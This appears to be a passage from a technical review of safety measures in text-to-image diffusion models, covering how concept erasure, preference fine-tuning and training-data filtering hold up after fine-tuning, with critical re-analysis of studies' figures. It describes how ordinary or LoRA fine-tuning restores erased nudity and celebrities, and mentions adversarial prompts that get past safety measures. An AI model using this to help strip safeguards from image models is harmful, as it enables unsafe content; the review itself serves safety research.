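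They also fine-tuned FLUX.1 [dev], a much newer model, on Pokémon. After 1,500 steps it drew more nudity, though they give only examples of this and no rate. They counted artists' signatures, which appeared in 3% of portraits before fine-tuning and 25% after 2,000 steps, even though the training pictures contained none. The FLUX.1 results are weaker evidence about safety training than the Stable Diffusion results, because Black Forest Labs has not disclosed how it made the model safe. FLUX.1 also tended to draw body parts unrealistically before fine-tuning, so some of the increase in nudity could be due to the model drawing bodies better.

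### Taking the safety edit off during training

The rows marked "detached" show the remedy that Kim and colleagues propose, called Modular LoRA. The developer stores the safety edit as a LoRA. Before fine-tuning, the trainer removes it, trains a second LoRA on the unprotected base model, and then loads both:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{new}}$$

Because the safety edit is absent during training, the new LoRA isn't pushed to learn the edit's opposite, which one of the sneaker LoRAs seems to have learned. When the researchers subtracted an ordinarily trained LoRA from the original model, the model drew less nudity even when the prompt asked for it. They show only sample pictures of this, but the rates in the table are consistent with it.

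The remedy worked well for SDD, which ended up slightly safer than before. With ESD, the rate still rose from 4.5% to 8.5% after training on the anime illustrations.

Modular LoRA suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers. It can't protect a downloaded model, because whoever fine-tunes it needs the unprotected base model. Kim and colleagues call it an intermediate solution.

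### An edit that people judged

The experiments so far relied on classifiers to label the pictures, but *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used human labelers. The study used UCE to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1 [schnell], fine-tuned the edited models on 1,220 Naruto pictures, and generated one picture for each of 50 prompts.

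On Stable Diffusion, the edit cut the number of unsafe pictures from 10 to 2 out of 50. The number rose to 8 after full fine-tuning, 11 after LoRA and 5 after DoRA, a variant of LoRA that learns the size and direction of each weight change separately. He and colleagues gave a never-edited copy the same training, and its count went from 10 to 8, 14 and 6, respectively. Subtracting these changes from those in the edited model leaves a loss of safety of 8, 5 and 7 pictures.

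However, Stable Diffusion's output filter was running during this test and replaced some pictures with black squares, so nobody could judge them. It blacked out 7 of the edited model's pictures before fine-tuning, 4 after LoRA, and none after full fine-tuning or DoRA. If all the black squares hid unsafe pictures, the edited model's count of unsafe pictures rose from 9 to 15 after LoRA but fell to 8 and 5 after the other two methods, so only LoRA made the model less safe. The filter makes many mistakes, so the truth is probably between this result and the one that counts only the visible unsafe pictures.

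The FLUX results don't have this problem, because the filter blacked out no pictures. After fine-tuning, the edited model's unsafe pictures rose from 3 to 7, while the never-edited model's fell from 11 to 9. The edited model's rise could be chance. If only four pictures changed between safe and unsafe, and each was equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. He and colleagues also report that 12 of the edited model's 43 safe pictures were no longer labelled safe after fine-tuning, which doesn't fit their totals. That leaves 31 safe pictures, and only 7 others could have become safe, so there could be at most 38 afterwards, but they count 40.

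The study therefore found an effect in the same direction as Kim and colleagues did, but it provides little evidence about the size of that effect. It also gives a reason not to assume that UCE is immune.

### Eleven methods on one scale

Alam and colleagues built SPQR (safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness to benign fine-tuning) to compare erasure methods under the same conditions. They tested eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three depths of fine-tuning. They trained either a LoRA for 1 to 3 passes through the data, the attention layers that process the prompt for 3 to 8 passes, or the whole denoiser for 10 to 20 passes.

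The general training data were about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. The multilingual tests used similar pictures with captions in Arabic, French, Hindi or Spanish. The specialist data were medical scans and illustrations in various styles. After training, the models generated pictures from harmful prompts, and the pictures were judged with NudeNet and LlavaGuard.

Their robustness score is

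$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h}}$$

where $\Delta h$ is the unsafe rate after fine-tuning minus the rate before. If the rate doesn't change, $\Delta h$ is zero and $R$ is 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the model became less safe, and a score above 0.5 means that it became safer. A method that kept its safety perfectly would therefore score 0.5 and not 1.

The size of the change depends on the units. If $h$ were a fraction between 0 and 1, $R$ could only lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The published scores run from 0.011 to 1.000, so $h$ must be a percentage, as it is in the formula for the safety score. The change in percentage points is then

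$$\Delta h = \ln\frac{1-R}{R}$$

which gives the following results for general data:

| Method | Unsafe rate before (%) | $R$, full fine-tuning | Implied change (points) | $R$, LoRA | Implied change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RECE | 6.2 | 0.980 | −3.9 | 0.980 | −3.9 |
| UCE | 7.4 | 0.942 | −2.8 | 0.819 | −1.5 |
| EraseDiff | 1.2 | 0.726 | −1.0 | 0.942 | −2.8 |
| SalUn | 0.2 | 0.726 | −1.0 | 1.000 | below −7 |
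| ESD | 6.4 | 0.684 | −0.8 | 0.950 | −2.9 |
| SPM | 8.0 | 0.684 | −0.8 | 0.571 | −0.3 |
| MACE | 0.4 | 0.657 | −0.7 | 0.670 | −0.7 |
| Scissorhands | 0.4 | 0.477 | +0.1 | 0.960 | −3.2 |
| STEREO | 0.8 | 0.383 | +0.5 | 0.923 | −2.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6 | 0.159 | +1.7 | 0.087 | +2.4 |
| FMN | 11.6 | 0.149 | +1.7 | 0.146 | +1.8 |

By Alam and colleagues' own formula, full fine-tuning raised FMN's unsafe rate from 11.6% to about 13.3%, and seven of the eleven methods became slightly safer. Changes this small are hard to distinguish from classifier errors, but they describe the results as a safety collapse.

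Some of the scores can't be right as they stand. SalUn's unsafe rate was 0.2% before fine-tuning, so it could not have fallen by even one point, let alone by more than 7. MACE, EraseDiff, Scissorhands and STEREO each have at least one score with the same problem. Either the safety and robustness scores come from different prompts, or the researchers didn't use the printed formula to calculate $R$. In the second case, the damage could be much larger than it appears from the table. The researchers don't publish the unsafe rates before and after fine-tuning, which would show how large the damage was, so their claim of a "collapse" rests on a few sample pictures.

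The overall SPQR score doesn't help either. It is the harmonic mean of four parts, and even the best method scores only 0.29 on one of them, prompt adherence. A method with that score and perfect marks on the other three would get about 0.62 overall, so RECE's winning 0.608 is close to the highest score possible at that level of prompt adherence.

The scores can still rank the methods, since a lower $R$ presumably means a worse result however the researchers calculated it. FMN and AdvUnlearn scored lowest on general data, on specialist data and on data with captions in other languages. Six methods averaged below 0.5 with captions in other languages, compared with four with English captions. The photographs were of the same kind, so the language of the captions must account for most of that difference, perhaps because Stable Diffusion's text encoder handles those languages poorly. Specialist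 data did the least damage, with only FMN and AdvUnlearn below 0.5. Medical scans probably have little in common with nudity or violence as the model represents them.

The choice of test prompts mattered even more. ESD scored 0.684 on ordinary harmful prompts and 0.020 on Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts designed to get past safety measures. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken a model in ways that appear only under adversarial prompts. RECE still scored 0.727 on Ring-A-Bell.

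When Alam and colleagues repeated the general test with four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the larger SDXL, UCE again scored highest and AdvUnlearn lowest.

### Why UCE and RECE did better than FMN and AdvUnlearn

RECE builds on UCE's formula. FMN weakens the model's attention to the unwanted word, while AdvUnlearn trains the model against hostile prompts. Alam and colleagues think, but did not test, that FMN and AdvUnlearn rely on narrow mechanisms that a small change to the weights can bypass, whereas UCE and RECE spread the safety edit over more of the network.

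The SPQR quality measurements roughly support the earlier explanation that a less damaging edit leaves less for fine-tuning to repair. They include the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a model's pictures are from real ones, so lower is better. The methods that lost safety had much more damage to repair. Full fine-tuning improved FID by 57 points for AdvUnlearn and 64 for FMN, compared with 1 for RECE and 11 for UCE.

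EraseDiff's SPQR results don't fit the damage explanation. Its FID improved by 217 points, the most of any method, yet it scored 0.726 for robustness. But in the tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, EraseDiff was among the methods that lost the most safety, as its unsafe rate rose from 32% to 88%. That result is probably more reliable, given the problems with the SPQR scores, and it supports the damage explanation.

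The two studies also got different results for ESD, which did badly in Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments and reasonably well on ordinary prompts in SPQR. The training pictures may explain part of the difference, because everyday photographs probably overlap less with an erased concept than pictures from the concept's own domain do.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

In SPQR, LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning for six of the eleven methods and more for four, with RECE tied. Alam and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that a LoRA can change the weights in only a few directions and so disturbs less of the safety edit. But with 5,000 pictures in batches of 16, their LoRAs also trained for only roughly 300 to 900 steps, compared with roughly 3,100 to 6,300 for the full models.

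A cleaner test varied the rank of the LoRA, which sets how many directions it can change. Raising the rank from 4 to 16 lowered UCE's score from 0.92 to 0.67 and SPM's from 0.74 to 0.40. The score fell for all four methods tested, on all three base models, which suggests that a bigger LoRA does more damage.

Kim and colleagues found a similar result in a direct comparison. Full fine-tuning of a fully trained ESD model on Pokémon raised the share of pictures that a general classifier flagged as unsafe from 9.2% to 13.6%, while LoRA fine-tuning of the same model left it almost unchanged at 8.9%. But when the safety edit was itself a LoRA, fine-tuning with another LoRA raised the share from 3.9% to 20.0%, so a small add-on can evidently undo a safety edit that is also small.

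He and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which training adds one new word to the model's vocabulary and leaves all the existing weights unchanged. They tested an edit that balanced men and women in pictures of jobs, rather than a safety edit. The balance shifted half as much as it did with full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA.

None of this makes LoRA safe. Suriyakumar and colleagues used LoRA when they brought ESD's erased celebrities back from 14% to 95%.

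### How quickly safety wears off

The fastest recorded loss of safety training took 20 steps of fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to erase ten celebrities from a model, then fine-tuned it on a set of 250 pictures of other celebrities. The model could then draw the erased celebrities again.

Kim and colleagues tracked their ESD models throughout fine-tuning and found that unsafe pictures increased sharply at the start, before the models had learned the cartoon style. As few as five training pictures caused this early increase. With so few pictures, nudity later declined because the model began to copy its training set. With all 848 pictures, nudity kept increasing, and a general classifier eventually flagged up to 70% of the pictures from some SDD models as unsafe.

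He and colleagues saw a slower change in one example, which they checked every 100 steps. The subject appeared undressed by step 800, about when the Naruto style became obvious. Because this example used a single prompt, the larger test is better evidence of whether nudity or style appears first. If nudity usually comes first, stopping early won't protect a hobbyist, because a model that has trained long enough to learn the new style has already lost some of its safety.

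All of these figures come from fine-tuning by people who weren't trying to restore erased content. Someone who retrains a model to bring that content back can do it cheaply.

### Old models and automatic judges

Nearly all of these numbers come from versions of Stable Diffusion that are several years old. In every experiment, the researchers added the erasure themselves. No group tested a developer's own documented, pre-release safety measure both before and after fine-tuning. The FLUX experiments are the closest to current practice, but they provide only one count from 50 prompts and one set of examples without a rate. Larger models might retain an erasure better because fine-tuning changes them less, or worse because they have learned more about the removed content.

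Most of the experiments also rely on classifiers to judge the pictures made before and after fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues warn that NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for breasts. When a model is fine-tuned on cartoons, its pictures change from mostly photographic to cartoons, and the classifier may make different mistakes on the two. Giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never had anything erased helps to rule this out. Kim and colleagues and He and colleagues made this comparison, but the SPQR results and those of Suriyakumar and colleagues lack it.

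The four groups used about a dozen training sets between them, mostly cartoons, celebrities and everyday photographs. These sets are enough to show that harmless fine-tuning can bring removed content back, but not to estimate how often this happens among the models that users publish. The groups compared erasure methods with one another, but not with filtering the training data. SPQR also did not include methods such as ResAlign that aim to survive later fine-tuning.

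Each experiment also used only one round of fine-tuning, but users often load several LoRAs at once or merge models that other people have already retrained. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover combinations of add-ons.

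## What has been measured about preference fine-tuning itself

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model pictures to imitate. Preference fine-tuning also uses pictures that people rejected, so it can push the model away from producing similar ones. Its effect on safety depends on which pictures people chose and how strongly the training follows their choices.

### Learning from pairs

Much of the research uses choices from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset. Anonymous users of a web app typed a prompt and picked the picture they liked better from those that image models generated. Each choice gives a preferred picture $x^+$ and a rejected picture $x^-$ for the same prompt $c$.

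Diffusion-DPO (DPO stands for direct preference optimization) trains an image model on such pairs. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out its loss in full. It starts from the denoiser's ordinary training error on a picture with added noise $\epsilon$:

$$\ell_\theta(x) = \left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\; t,\; c) - \epsilon \right\rVert^2$$

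Here $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mix of picture and noise at step $t$. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference, has its own error $\ell_{\text{ref}}(x)$ on the same noisy picture. The software combines the four errors for a pair:

$$\Delta = \left[\ell_\theta(x^+) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+)\right] - \left[\ell_\theta(x^-) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\right]$$

The first bracket is negative if the model has become better than the reference at denoising the preferred picture. The second is positive if it has become worse at denoising the rejected one. Either change lowers $\Delta$, and the loss falls with it:

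$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\,\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(-\beta\, T\, \omega_t\, \Delta\right)$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $T$ is the total number of noise steps, $\omega_t$ is a weight for the current noise level, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss responds to $\Delta$. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Once the model clearly separates the preferred image from the rejected one, the loss is close to zero and that pair has little further influence on training.

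Preference fine-tuning moves a model toward or away from nudity mainly through pairs in which only one picture shows it. When both pictures show nudity, most of what they share cancels out, so the pair has little effect in either direction.

The loss can also fall while the model gets worse at drawing preferred pictures, as long as it worsens more at drawing rejected ones. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, saw something similar in a toy experiment with two-dimensional data. A model trained with an objective like Diffusion-DPO's avoided the rejected points so strongly that it drifted away from the preferred ones too. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, uses a liked or disliked label for each picture instead of pairs, and pictures that the model already handles very well or very badly have little influence on it.

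### Training against a score

Reward-based training adds a second network, the reward model. Developers train it on people's choices to give any picture a score $r$ for a given prompt. They then train the image model to produce pictures that score higher. PickScore, for example, was trained on Pick-a-Pic. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a newer reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of pictures from more than 100 image models.

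Most reward models are neural networks, so one approach is to calculate how a small change to each of the image model's weights would change the score, then adjust the weights to raise it. Another is to generate several pictures for a prompt, score them, and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Both approaches train the image model on its own new pictures, while Diffusion-DPO uses a fixed set of picture pairs. Reward-based training can therefore lead the model to produce high-scoring pictures of a kind that nobody voted on, including pictures that people would dislike.

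To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of pictures has moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that without a penalty, the optimal model draws only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. The unsafe rate for that prompt would then be either 0% or 100%.

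### How far a taste for nudity could raise the unsafe rate

With the penalty, the optimum for a given prompt is

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Diffusion-DPO aims for the same optimum without calculating $r$ separately. Suppose that every unsafe picture scores $a$ points more than every safe one, and that scores don't differ in any other way. If $q$ is the unsafe rate, then

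$$\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} = e^{\,a/\beta}\;\frac{q_{\text{ref}}}{1-q_{\text{ref}}}$$

Training multiplies the odds of an unsafe picture by $e^{a/\beta}$. Raising the unsafe rate from 4.4% to 5.8% takes a factor of about 1.34, while raising it from 1% to 20% takes a factor of about 25. A mild preference for nudity that gives a factor of 1.34 would therefore raise a safety-trained model's unsafe rate from 1% to only 1.3%.

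But $\beta$ is in the exponent, so the same votes can lead to a small rise or a very large one, depending on the value the developer chooses. For the same taste, dividing $\beta$ by 11 increases the factor from 1.34 to about 25.

Training may not reach this optimum in practice, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and a network can't adjust the probability of each picture separately, especially with a small LoRA. Software also can't calculate a diffusion model's KL divergence exactly, so it penalises differences between the two models' noise predictions instead. Jena and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at penalty strengths that worked well for the larger SDXL.

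Preference fine-tuning can reduce unsafe output even when some labels favour harmful pictures. Lei and colleagues trained an add-on that adapts a model to the tastes of 1,000 simulated users. For unsafe prompts on topics a user allowed, the researchers labelled the harmful picture as the preferred one. Yet even with the most permissive of five test profiles, the add-on cut the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 50.5% to 25.6% on the researchers' own test prompts. The drop probably occurred because the many other pairs, in which the safe picture was preferred, outweighed the permissive ones.

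The formula also doesn't account for accidental reversal of an erasure. Training on well-liked portraits could restore part of a model's ability to generate nudity, even if no voter ever chose a nude.

### Before and after in Stable Diffusion 1.5

Li and colleagues made the most direct measurement of what preference fine-tuning does to safety. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic with Diffusion-KTO and compared it with the original model and a published Diffusion-DPO version. A CLIP-based checker then flagged the following percentages of pictures as unsafe:

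| Test prompts | Original model | After KTO | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick-a-Pic | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| HPSv2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The HPSv2 prompts are milder because their makers filtered out inappropriate ones. Li and colleagues call the increase marginal.

They don't state how many pictures they checked, which decides whether the differences could be chance. Elsewhere in the paper they use 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts with five pictures each, and they give the size of the HPSv2 set as 3,500 prompts. The next table gives the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect, from an ordinary two-sided test of two proportions:

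| Comparison with the original | Factor on the odds | One picture per prompt | Five pictures per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KTO, Pick-a-Pic | 1.24 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| DPO, Pick-a-Pic | 1.34 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| KTO or DPO, HPSv2 | 1.30 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

With one picture per prompt, none of the differences can be distinguished from chance. With five, the difference for DPO can be distinguished on both prompt sets, and the difference for KTO only on HPSv2. However, the five-picture column overstates the evidence because the test treats pictures from the same prompt as independent, and they tend to be alike.

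All three Pick-a-Pic percentages are multiples of 0.2, which hints at the smaller sample. Percentages from 500 pictures must be multiples of 0.2, but with 2,500 pictures, all three figures would fit that pattern only about one time in five. A test that compared the models prompt by prompt could detect smaller differences, but the paper doesn't include the results needed to run one.

If the sample was 500 pictures per model, the 95% confidence interval for DPO on Pick-a-Pic runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 4.1. The results are therefore consistent with a small rise or none, and make a large rise unlikely for this model and these prompts. They can't show whether safety training survives, because nobody had erased anything from the starting model.

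### What PickScore rewards

Li and colleagues warn that the preferences in Pick-a-Pic may be biased towards inappropriate pictures, since online users wrote its prompts. The site's moderators removed users who generated sexual content, but *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that many prompts for such content remain. The paper suggests that training with PickScore may therefore produce more unsafe pictures even from harmless prompts, but it does not measure this.

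Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, left the image model's weights unchanged and measured the preference by adjusting each picture's starting noise to raise its score from a reward model. The prompts were harmless, such as a photo of a woman holding a phone. Raising the PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged, on average by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. In the worst combination of reward model and image model, the rise was 25 points. PickScore raised the share more than any other reward model they tried.

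This is good evidence that PickScore gives higher scores to more sexual pictures of women. It doesn't show what fine-tuning would do, because the search pushed each picture separately towards a higher score. The researchers also counted every picture that the classifier put above the lowest of its four levels, so many may have been only mildly suggestive. Both differences could help explain why these rises are so much larger than those Li and colleagues found.

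Friedrich and colleagues found that unsafe pictures also became more common without any such preference, after ordinary fine-tuning on attractive, harmless pictures. A rise after preference fine-tuning may therefore come partly from the attractive pictures rather than entirely from the ranking.

### Preferences that favour safe pictures

Developers can also use preference fine-tuning to make a model safer. In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a language model write unsafe prompts about 723 concepts and a harmless version of each prompt. The image model generated a picture from each prompt, and Diffusion-DPO trained it to prefer the harmless picture even when the prompt was unsafe. A second loss term used the same two pictures with the harmless prompt, to preserve the model's ability to follow ordinary requests. The researchers trained a separate LoRA for each of seven categories,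 such as violence and hate, and merged them into one.

Preference fine-tuning lowered the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 51% to 7% on the study's own test prompts, and from 36% to 11% on I2P, a set of prompts written by people. When the preferred picture was a plain black image instead of a harmless picture, the rate fell only to 21%.

Lei and colleagues later tested the same method under its earlier name, SafetyDPO, and found a much smaller effect. On prompts from the same collection, it lowered the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 43.2% to 36.3%. Both groups used NudeNet and Q16 to judge the pictures. In the later test, the older erasure method ESD also barely lowered the rate, although Liu and colleagues had found that it more than halved it. Some general difference between the set-ups, such as how the researchers trained or configured the methods, may therefore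 explain much of the gap. The 7% figure is hard to rely on until someone explains the gap.

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, used a reward instead of pairs. Their reward measures how well a picture matches its prompt, using a CLIP-style network that turns both into vectors. If the prompt is unsafe, the software first shifts its vector $z_{\text{text}}$ in a "safe" direction $v$, which it calculates from descriptions of safe and unsafe pictures:

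$$r = z_{\text{image}} \cdot \frac{z_{\text{text}} + s\,v}{\lVert z_{\text{text}} + s\,v \rVert}$$

where $s$ sets the size of the shift. The image model still receives the original prompt, but it earns the highest reward for a safer version of the scene. It draws several pictures for each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Kumar and colleagues report two versions of the model, and their abstract combines the best result of each:

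| Model | Inappropriate pictures (%) | Body parts detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.9 | 646 |
| Main version | 18.1 | 31 |
| Version with only unsafe descriptions | 33.4 | 15 |

The detections include feet, bellies and armpits. Excluding these, the count is 304 for the original model, 4 for the main version and 3 for the other, so the two versions are about equally good at avoiding nudity. The main version is much better on other harms. Violent pictures fell from 46% to 17%, even though its unsafe training prompts were all about nudity.

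The main version also followed complex prompts better than the original model, but its FID worsened from 37 to 52. The researchers attribute the worse FID to training on generated pictures. Another version, trained with a reward that only penalized similarity to unsafe prompts, removed nearly all nudity, but its pictures lost their structure and no longer matched any prompt.

*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies this approach to faster models that need only a few denoising steps, training them on pairs of pictures with and without nudity.

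Neither AlignGuard nor SafeDiffusion-R1 tests whether its safety training survives later fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues recommend merging the safety LoRA into the weights and publishing only the merged model, which they say makes the safety training hard to reverse without retraining. Merging stops users from simply detaching the LoRA, but people do retrain open models.

### The missing experiment

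We found no study that fine-tunes a safety-trained image model on people's preferences and measures its safety before and after, so there is very little direct evidence on whether safety training survives preference fine-tuning.

Preference fine-tuning could preserve the safety training or weaken it. The safety-trained model would be the reference, so the loss would discourage large departures from it, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do. But the pictures in Pick-a-Pic came from off-the-shelf models, and some are sexual. Whenever voters preferred a nude picture to a clothed one, the pair would train the model towards the erased content.

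A useful experiment would take two copies of a model from which nudity has been erased, then train one on Pick-a-Pic with Diffusion-DPO and the other on only the preferred pictures with ordinary fine-tuning. If only the Diffusion-DPO copy lost its safety, the ranking would be the likely cause, whereas a similar loss in both would suggest the pictures themselves or accidental repair. Li and colleagues did train a model on only the preferred pictures, but they started from the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 and don't report how many of the trained model's pictures the checker flagged.

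## Filtering the training data and how long its effect lasts

A model that never saw unsafe pictures has no erased ability for fine-tuning to restore, so data filtering might last longer than concept erasure.

*No Safe Dose*, a May 2026 study by Friedrich and colleagues, tests whether the effect of filtering survives fine-tuning. They trained the same image model from scratch seven times, each time on a set of pictures with a different share of unsafe images. They measured each model's unsafe rate, fine-tuned all seven on safe pictures, and measured again.

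### One model, seven training sets

The training images came from three public collections of AI-generated images, 7.94 million in total. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. The researchers removed these to make the cleanest set and repeated them to make two sets with a higher share of unsafe images. They also built three smaller sets. Every model trained for 100,000 steps and then generated an image for each of 10,000 prompts.

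| Pictures in the training set | Unsafe share (%) | Unsafe pictures, with repeats | Unsafe rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6 |
| 7.9 million (unaltered) | 1.2 | 96,000 | 20.6 |
| 8.2 million | 5.0 | 412,000 | 25.5 |
| 8.6 million | 9.6 | 829,000 | 26.4 |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 12,100 | 21.5 |
| 1 million | 9.6 | 96,000 | 26.2 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 23.5 |

The unsafe rate rises with the share of unsafe pictures in the training data, then levels off. Raising that share from zero to 1.2% adds four points to the rate, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% adds less than one. A filter that misses half of the unsafe pictures therefore gives less than half the benefit of removing them all. On a smaller set of 4,000 prompts, halving the unsafe share from 1.2% to 0.6% lowered the rate by 1.6 points, and removing the rest lowered it by another 2.7.

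Almost all of the effect appears on adversarial prompts, where the rate rose from 18.3% for the cleanest model to 29.2% for the most contaminated. On harmless prompts, all seven models stayed between 0.5% and 1.5%, so an ordinary user would not notice a difference between them.

Filtering worked best on nudity and sexual content. Nudity appeared in 2.7% of the cleanest model's pictures, compared with 4.5% of the unaltered model's. Weapons made up more than a third of the flagged training pictures, but removing them lowered the share of weapon pictures only from 3.7% to 2.9%. Removing the unsafe images did not measurably reduce picture quality. A model three times as large produced unsafe pictures at nearly the same rates.

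Friedrich and colleagues also trained more copies of the cleanest and unaltered models from different random starting points, and generated pictures from each several times. Their published grid of results appears to contain a copying error, because the first row repeats the first column for both models. Without that row and column, the four remaining clean models have average unsafe rates between 15% and 19%, and the four unaltered models just under 22%. Filtering therefore does lower the unsafe rate, but the figure for any single clean model could easily be two points off.

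### Share, number and exposure

The share of unsafe pictures in the training set evidently matters more than the number of different unsafe pictures. Two models in the table trained on the same 96,000 unsafe pictures. The unsafe rate was 20.6% when these were mixed into 7.9 million images and 26.2% when they were mixed into 1 million. Cutting the set from 7.9 million to 1 million images while keeping the unsafe share at 1.2% left only an eighth as many unsafe pictures, but the rate hardly changed.

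This fits how diffusion models learn, because training pushes the model to match how common different pictures are for a given caption, which depends on proportions. So a developer can also lower the unsafe rate by adding safe pictures, and a web-sized collection gets no protection from its size if the share of unsafe pictures stays the same. With the same share, the unsafe rate was similar across set sizes except at 100,000 pictures, where it was higher, possibly because that set was too small and uniform.

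But the comparison leaves out how often the model saw each picture. If $p$ is the unsafe share, $S$ the number of steps and $B$ the number of pictures per step, the number of times a model sees an unsafe picture is

$$E = p\,S\,B$$

Both models were trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images each. The model trained on 7.9 million images processed unsafe ones about 310,000 times. The model trained on 1 million images, including the same 96,000 unsafe ones, processed those about 2.5 million times because it went through its smaller set more often. Its higher rate could be due to the larger share of unsafe images in its training set or to the greater number of times it processed each one.

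To separate the effect of share from that of exposure, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model with an unsafe share of 0.6% for twice as long. Doubling the exposure raised its rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%. By then it had seen about as many unsafe pictures as the unaltered model had after normal training, while the unaltered model scored 20.0% on the same prompts. This suggests that share matters more than exposure, but the result comes from one training run, and the 1.2-point gap could be chance. There is much stronger evidence that share matters more than the number of different pictures.

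### Unsafe pictures from a clean training set

LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe training pictures, which could explain the cleanest model's 16.6% rate. Friedrich and colleagues ran three other classifiers on the pictures it had passed, and only 1.0% were flagged by at least two of the three. When they trained a model only on pictures that all four classifiers had passed, its rate was still 13.6%.

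AI-generated training pictures don't explain the remaining unsafe output either. A model trained on 1.5 million real web photographs, filtered in the same way, scored 23.1%, which is higher than the unaltered model, which was trained on 96,000 unsafe pictures. The choice of safe pictures can therefore matter more than whether the developer filters out the unsafe ones.

The text encoder accounts for some of it, since the rate was lower with SafeCLIP. But the rate did not fall when the researchers removed the main direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts in their usual encoder, T5-Gemma.

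Friedrich and colleagues conclude, by ruling out other causes, that the denoiser combines harmless elements into unsafe scenes. A model that can draw people, kitchen knives and red paint has most of what it needs to draw a violent picture. But some of the remaining 16.6% may be classifier error. A quarter of the way through training, when the clean model's pictures were presumably still crude, LlavaGuard flagged about 30% of them as unsafe, roughly twice the final rate. The model had been trained on nothing unsafe, so LlavaGuard was probably reacting to badly drawn pictures.

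The rate per picture also understates the problem with a downloaded model, because a home user can try a prompt as often as they like. When the clean model generated 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts from the test set, about 16% of the pictures were unsafe, but 42% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture.

### After fine-tuning on attractive pictures

Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of which any of the four classifiers had flagged. The unsafe rate rose in every model. These are the results for the four large training sets:

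| Unsafe share in training (%) | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Rise (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16.6 | 25.3 | 8.7 |
| 1.2 | 20.6 | 26.6 | 6.0 |
| 5.0 | 25.5 | 29.9 | 4.4 |
| 9.6 | 26.4 | 32.2 | 5.8 |

Fine-tuning left the cleanest model less safe than the unaltered model had been beforehand. The gap between the cleanest and most contaminated models shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9, so filtering kept about 70% of its advantage over a heavily contaminated training set. But a developer deciding whether to filter this collection would compare the top two rows, where the gap shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3 and only about a third of the benefit remained. A 1.3-point gap could disappear in another training run.

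The unaltered model also rose by 6.0 points, so undoing the filtering can't explain most of the clean model's rise. The remaining 2.7 points are the benefit that filtering lost relative to not filtering, but that figure is uncertain because individual clean models vary by about two points. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that better realism explains the rise.

Damage to the model could also raise the rate. The fine-tuning lasted 20,000 steps, or about 1,600 passes through the small set. When the researchers repeated this schedule on a model with SafeCLIP, its pictures broke down into artifacts that LlavaGuard flagged. They then tried 1,000 steps, and the rate for the clean model with the usual encoder again rose by 8.7 points, so the rise doesn't depend on the extreme length of the first test.

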